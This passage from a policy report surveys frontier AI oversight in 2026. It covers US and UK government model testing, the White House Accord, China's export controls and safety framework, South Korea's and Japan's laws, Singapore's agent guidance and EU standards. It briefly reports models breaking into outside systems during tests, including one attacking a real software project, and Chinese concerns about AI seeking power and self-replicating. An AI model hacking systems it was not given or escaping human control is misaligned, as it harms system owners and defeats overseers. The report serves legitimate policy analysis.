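Supporters of the Illinois law can partly answer this objection. The auditor must check both that the developer followed its policy and that the policy covers all ten required subjects, including how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A policy that left out thresholds would fail, and one as vague as the competitor's might too. The developer must also publish its policy, so customers and researchers can notice if it is weaker than others, and legislators can respond.

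But a developer could pass the audit with a clear description of a poor method. It might set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability so high that no current model would reach it. The auditor could confirm that the developer had applied the threshold, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether it was sensible. The EU's AI Office can at least challenge a developer's reasons for accepting a risk.

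Schwab proposes that assessors repeat some of the developer's tests, try to break its safeguards and judge whether the policy itself is adequate. She also wants an independent body to accredit them, because a developer that chooses and pays its assessor has influence over the findings. She cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it.

Repeating tests and attacking safeguards seem feasible now, since the AI Security Institute already tests other organizations' models. Judging adequacy is harder. Schwab acknowledges that there is no authoritative standard for it, but thinks legislators should require the assessment first and let regulators work out the criteria. Until they do, auditors could apply different standards, and a developer could choose the most lenient auditor. Illinois avoided that problem by asking auditors a narrower question, but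 this lets some weak policies pass.

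## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

From 2028, Illinois will rely on private auditors to check developers. The American and British governments already test new models themselves, often before release, but only with the developer's consent. Neither country has a law that requires a developer to hand over a model for testing.

### The case for testing by agreement

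Governments can set up voluntary testing quickly. President Trump ordered a new federal testing framework on 2 June 2026, and officials finished it by the beginning of August. Testers can also change what they look for from one model to the next, whereas a legislature has to amend a statute to cover a new danger.

Governments also know things that private auditors don't. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence for the United States, studies how other countries' hackers work. It could build a test from that knowledge, but publishing the test would show the hackers what it had learned. Secrecy also keeps a test useful. Models learn from tests that circulate widely, and their scores then become poor measures of their ability, as Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

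A developer may be more open about a model's faults with a tester that can't fine it. The testing also doesn't have to delay a release by much, because government experts can work while the developer finishes its own checks. Avoiding delays matters to an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China's.

### From deregulation to the June order

Trump began his second term by revoking Biden's order on AI, and the government then spent more than a year removing rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the main steps, including an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and an order against state AI laws that December. But the plan also prioritized model evaluations and national security assessments, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Testing therefore remained part of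 federal policy, though developers had no duty to take part.

Claude Mythos Preview made government testing more urgent. In the spring, U.S. officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and an early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May the review had become voluntary, with government access to models for up to 90 days.

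Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation. Twelve days later he signed an order that cut the 90 days to 30.

BGR calls the signed order "scaled-back", while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes it as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Both could be fair, because changing one number cuts the testers' time by two-thirds but leaves almost all the text intact.

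### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers whose models do well enough on that benchmark.

The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

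Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government testers could have it from 1 September, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. They would see the model two months before the public.

A benchmark of this kind avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, since it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But it is narrower than the EU's rules or the state laws. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, however much computation went into training it.

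The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to fix first. That could help a community bank with a backlog like the one British firms described to the FCA, although the bank's staff would still have to install the patches.

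### How voluntary the testing is

Under Section 3, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the government also lacks the legal power to make developers join the framework.

But the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In the two months after Trump signed the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it more widely. The Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Companies that saw this may think it safer to cooperate. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing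 partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants protections for developers. When the review period ends, a developer should be free to release its model unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it. The developer should also get written reasons and a right of appeal. Without these protections, "up to 30 days" is a weaker limit than it appears, because the order does not specify when the period starts or what happens when it ends.

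Customers need predictability too. When the government shut down Anthropic's models, firms that depended on them lost access without warning. Bank supervisors had been telling firms to plan for a supplier's failure, but a government decision caused this loss of access.

### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported that day in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

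On 9 September, a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. Small developers can ask the government whether their models are covered, but they can't plan for a review without knowing its standards.

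The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it appears to have remained secret since. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even reveal that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement is some evidence that OpenAI can work with the reviewers, but it doesn't show whether they found a problem or whether OpenAI fixed it.

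Officials could publish much more without helping hackers. De Mooy points to encryption export rules, which for decades gave companies a public threshold based on key length while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could similarly describe the abilities that lead to a review and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were.

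### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department has a testing body that began under Biden. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

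CAISI tests models that developers agree to share. This spring it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The June order does not mention CAISI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role in the framework, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

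The center still develops tests. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the center. The questions cover knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as how to make a particular compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Customers could use results like these to choose a model, and the results cover a danger that the June order leaves out.

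But the center has stopped publishing its own assessments of models. De Mooy writes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An Associated Press article in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. Buyers therefore cannot compare the government's findings on AI models the way they can compare crash tests.

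The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both are possible, and outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening as long as the findings stay private.

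| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Access to models before release | By agreement | By agreement |
| Publishes its own model assessments | Stopped in 2026 | Yes, for some models |
| Director | Acting | Henry de Zoete |

### The White House Accord

After several models had broken into outside systems during tests, the administration turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each promised four layers of protection:

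1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

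These layers could prevent some ordinary failures. If an engineer switched off a monitoring tool to speed up a test, the internal team might notice. If that team ignored the problem under pressure from managers, the auditor could tell the board. The Accord also covers models in training, whereas the EU may have trouble applying its law to tests before release.

Each company still decides what its controls should be. The Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. Illinois's audits will have the same problem, but Illinois will at least make developers publish a redacted report. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything.

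Trump described the approach as "self-policing". According to the Associated Press, the administration had not explained by November how it would check that companies kept their promises. On 3 December it agreed some deadlines with them, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge an auditor's work than to see whether a company has announced an auditor.

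The Accord might still have some legal effect. Voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). For example, someone harmed by a model could argue in court that its developer was careless not to have an outside auditor when its main competitors had promised to hire one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

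The signatories accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law, but the administration has not asked for that yet. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

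On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

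The task force will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This could fill a gap, since developers now report serious incidents to California and the European Commission but have no general federal duty to report them. Congress would have to grant any new powers.

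Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that appointing intelligence and defence officials makes AI safety a matter of national security and secrecy, and gives less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers, so its chairman's role partly answers this criticism. But the June framework, which is secret and covers cyber operations, fits Toh's description well.

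### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 and made the institute's expertise central to its AI safety policy. The institute regularly tests new models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Microsoft signed agreements with the British and American bodies on the same day this spring, and the British agreement was deliberately broader, according to Superintelligence.

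The institute's tests of Mythos Preview in April covered hacking exercises and simulated attacks on networks. The institute also examines whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether they could act outside human control, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. It is part of the government but is not a regulator, so it can't fine a developer or stop a release.

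The institute's published results have been useful well beyond Britain because they gave banks and other outsiders an independent check on Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Government testing also has risks. In July, a model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved American organisations on 1 September without testing by the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

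On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company confirmed it publicly.

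A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. "They're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

This is reasonable in that each extra organisation holding an unreleased model is another place someone could steal it from, and the government that tests first can repair its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If a model can find a flaw in that software, keeping the model from British testers delays their warning, and the flaw remains just as dangerous.

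De Zoete had written about the Mythos model to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He also said the institute was in daily conversation with companies including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in ability across the industry.

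Responding to Politico's report, a spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with American officials and the leading developers. The spokesperson added that the risks cross borders and that "no country can tackle them alone", but did not dispute the report or explain how the institute would get access in future.

De Zoete was right that the institute had not lost all its access. But it appears to have been denied Mythos 5.1 even though it kept Anthropic's trust, because the obstacle was the US government. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays Politico's account, describes the companies as having to choose between disappointing the institute and angering the White House. Disappointing the institute was less risky because it had no legal claim on the models.

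### The promised British law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated a softer version of the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but it published no bill in 2025. In September 2026, with Andy Burnham now prime minister, the institute still depended on companies to give it access voluntarily.

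A law could require developers to let the institute test a frontier model before they sell it in Britain. Such a law would have strengthened the institute's position in September, because a company could have answered the White House's reported request by saying that British law required it to allow the testing.

A British law would not have settled the matter. The US government could turn its request into an order, as it did with export controls against Anthropic in the summer. The company would then have to break American law or keep its model out of Britain. Mythos 5.1 was not available in Britain, so a law that applied only to models on the British market might not have covered it.

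## Laws and official guidance in China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea has had a law covering frontier models since January 2026. China regulates AI through several separate sets of rules rather than a single law. Japan passed a law in 2025 that calls for companies to cooperate but includes no fines. Singapore has published voluntary guidance on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

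### China's rules without an AI law

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and register it with the authorities. That covers nearly every chatbot. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so a developer can train and test a powerful model without registering it.

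The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out basic safety requirements for these services. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register. Its list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values". A chatbot that freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests would be unlikely to pass, even if it refused to help with weapons.

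Since September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can see or hear and a label in the file's metadata. The metadata label allows a platform to recognise a fake video even after someone crops out the visible mark.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duties. Another change matters more to companies, as it raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

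Chinese officials put political stability first in their public statements too. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026). The first was hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours. The second was cyberattacks, for which he cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.

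### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers more dangers than the registration rules, but it is non-binding guidance. A national standards committee, TC260, writes it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

Version 2.0 of the framework came out in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The framework considers the possibility of an advanced AI obtaining resources, replicating itself and seeking power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. It also warns that AI could spread knowledge of how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Legislators in Brussels and California are worried about much the same catastrophes.

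TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. A new appendix covers AI agents, and OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* compares it to a personnel system. Under the appendix, a company should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and have a person approve its high-risk actions. When retiring an agent, the company should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes still running.

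OhmyNews also points out how broad the list of risks has become. It includes threats to the state's ideology, damage to cultural diversity and other countries' export controls on technology. A small company could struggle to tell which of these deserves its attention. The framework addresses this with a five-level scale of risk, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

The checks are also incomplete. In CNR's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said the system combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But an official from the internet regulator's data and technology centre said in the same report that China urgently needed regular expert tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

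Parts of the framework may become binding as the authorities turn them into standards. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. According to Outlook India, China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said would be the world's first.

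### Export controls and open-weight models

The clearest change after the cyber-capable models of 2026 was to China's export rules. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning in July that the government might change its approach to these models.

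On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell one of these technologies abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The Chinese authorities had already forced the reversal of one such deal after a security review. Meta had agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore.

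ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would cover the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of calls from users

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data". This means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

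The test based on parameters is there for a good reason. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time, as its name indicates. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the calculation would be:

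6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

If the model used all its parameters for every token, the same training would take 5 × 10^26 operations. The model therefore exceeds a threshold based on total parameters but not one based only on computation. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and warns that developers could avoid the test by building models slightly below the limit.

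China's commerce ministry says it wants to support open-source AI, and the draft is lenient toward open release. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports how the ministry would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or API | Not covered |
| Has already made the technology public | Not covered |
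| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost immediately |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Licence required |

An automatic licence notifies the government of a release but is not a safety test. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

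The draft is much stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws. This distinction will be hard to apply to general-purpose models, which can become good at hacking without being specifically trained for it, as Mythos Preview did.

Some developers are already being more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had weaker offensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without weights. The draft may not be the only reason, since Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the weights in August, two months before the ministries published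 the draft. Developers also had cause for concern about criminal use. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

The main criticism of the draft is that it creates uncertainty for companies that want to sell abroad. The top-ten test is especially vague, because the draft names no ranking body and a weaker but widely used model could qualify because of the number of calls it receives. The ministry replied that the controls are narrow and that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technology. This reply is convincing for companies that sell access online, but a developer that installs models on foreign customers' servers would not know from one month to the next whether it needed a licence.

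### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It sets safety duties for the most capable models, as California does, and rules for sensitive uses of AI, as the EU does.

The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI systems, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A company responsible for such a system may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the science ministry on how it does so.

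The "high-impact" category depends instead on how AI is used, and covers ten fields, including energy, healthcare, hiring, lending and education. Companies need a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise and intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act's transparency rules cover generative AI more widely. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the safety and high-impact duties can both apply to the same system. A bank that used a very large model to decide on loans could have both sets of duties.

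Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, it is not always obvious which company has to do what. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticises the Act for giving little detail on this and leaving much of it to a later decree and guidelines.

The highest fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, or about a fiftieth of California's maximum. The ministry is deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials could extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

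Industry-minded critics think the Act does too much. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act's definitions include ordinary tools, that its labelling rules and compute threshold are blunt, and that it burdens companies with paperwork instead of judging how well their systems perform. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly, according to Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). It also set up a help desk. Because there is a grace period and the maximum fine is low, an honest mistake would cost a company little, though companies still have to spend time working out whether the law applies to them.

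Some South Korean legislators think the AI Basic Act does too little about dangerous models. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Other bills would relax the labelling rules, for example by exempting pictures in which AI only corrected the colours.

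The power to designate models would close a gap in coverage. South Koreans use Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones, but by Epoch AI's estimates, every Chinese model released by late October was below the Korean threshold.

There is little evidence yet of how the Act works in practice. OhmyNews reported in the autumn that the ministry had received only about a dozen requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact. This could mean that few companies are unsure about their systems' status, or that few see a reason to ask while the ministry is deferring fines.

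### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's government is particularly worried about using AI too little. When it proposed its AI law, it said the country was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology. The law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), describes AI as a fundamental technology for developing Japan's economy and society. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which followed in December, aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

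Japan's AI Promotion Act gives most of the work to the government, which must support research, share computing power and data, train people and write guidelines in line with international standards. An AI Strategy Headquarters chaired by the prime minister coordinates this work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate. The reasoning is that fear of penalties could discourage the adoption the government wants, while guidelines can change as quickly as the technology.

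Companies face no fine for ignoring the Act. The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, then give the company guidance and advice. It can also publish information about the case, including the company's name if it thinks this necessary, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Being named could do real damage to a bank or a well-known manufacturer, but would have much less effect on a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

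Japan cannot force an uncooperative developer to test its model. An article from Law.asia defends the country's approach as a deliberate combination of a promotional law, detailed voluntary guidelines and existing laws that the authorities can enforce. Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws do apply to AI, but they mostly work after someone has suffered harm. They do not require a developer to find out before release whether its model can break into a power company's computer systems.

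### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's guidance covers companies that use AI agents. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote the framework and updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

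Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. The following example of a shop that wants an agent to handle refunds shows how they fit together.

1. **Limit the risk in advance.** The shop lets the agent see orders and issue refunds of up to $100, but gives it no access to payroll or supplier accounts.
2. **Make people accountable.** A named manager is responsible for the agent, and staff approve larger refunds.
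3. **Use technical controls.** Engineers test the agent before launch, monitor what it does and can switch it off.
4. **Help users act responsibly.** Customers know that they are dealing with an agent, and staff learn to recognise its mistakes.

The framework recommends human approval only for an agent's important or irreversible actions. This is more practical than constant supervision, which the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden considered unrealistic. The framework also notes that people may approve an agent's requests without reading them properly once the agent has been right many times.

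According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but a company remains legally accountable for what its agents do, whether it built or bought them. This partly answers the criticism that a company can ignore the framework without penalty. If the shop's agent sent customers' details to a stranger, the shop could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The answer is weaker for faults inside the model, because the shop controls the agent's permissions but cannot examine how the developer trained the model, and the framework does not require the developer to disclose this.

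### One model in four countries

| | Who is covered | What comes first | What happens to a company that doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Public AI services; exporters of listed technology | Political and social stability | Suspended services, fines or blocked deals |
| South Korea | Companies behind very large models, sensitive uses and generative AI | Preventing serious harm while supporting industry | An order or a fine of up to 30 million won, mostly deferred in 2026 |
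| Japan | Companies that develop or use AI | Adoption | Official advice and possibly public naming |
| Singapore | Organisations that use AI agents | Reliable agents | Nothing under the framework; liability under other laws |

The differences matter most for a model just below the usual definition of frontier. For example, a Chinese developer might release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and companies in all four countries might use it to build agents that assess loan applications.

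In China, a company offering the agent to the public would have to register the service and label its output. The developer would register the technology before licensing it abroad, and would probably get an automatic licence for the open release under the draft rules. In South Korea, the model is too small for the safety duties, but a lender using it for loans would have the duties for high-impact AI. A Japanese lender would have guidelines to follow and existing financial laws to obey. In Singapore, the framework would advise the lender to restrict the agent's access and have staff approve important decisions.

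If the same model were also very good at hacking, none of these binding rules would clearly require anyone to test that ability before the developer published the weights.

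## Technical standards for frontier AI

Legislators usually write testing duties in broad terms and leave the detail to technical standards. A law might require developers to test a model's hacking ability, for example, without defining what counts as a proper test.

### Why broad duties need standards

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect them with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. One developer might encrypt its model's weights but let 300 employees copy them, while another might keep the weights on isolated machines and require two people to approve every copy. Both could call their security adequate, and they may not find out who is right until someone steals the weights and the case reaches court. A standard could settle much of this in advance by specifying who may copy the weights, what the company must log and how often outsiders should try to break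 in.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every company has to devise its own way of proving that it complies. Assessors then have to judge a different kind of evidence each time and can't easily compare companies. The argument is persuasive because if nobody can check whether a company is meeting a duty, compliance depends on that company's honesty.

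### From request to legal effect

EN 18286 is the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. A company selling software that scores loan applicants, for example, needs written procedures for designing and testing it, managing its data and reporting serious incidents.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, according to the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, wrote the draft. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex matches the requirements to the legal provisions they support.

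National bodies then had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment on the draft, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner or liaison organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. A final vote closed on 11 June, according to the listing for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July.

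Publication of EN 18286 had no legal effect under the Act, and the Commission first had to check that the standard reflected the law and its original request. It often hires consultants for this, but for AI it chose to use its own staff. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, with effect from 14 October 2026. The whole process took 41 months.

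Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with Article 17. It no longer has to defend its own method in detail. The presumption covers only Article 17, so the company selling the loan software would still have to show in other ways that the software was accurate and secure. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

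### Why the standards came late

The committee started work more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it was writing technical detail for a law that could still change. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. That April, CEN and CENELEC said editing, consultations and votes would take much of 2025 and, for some standards, part of 2026, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission extended the deadline to August 2026.

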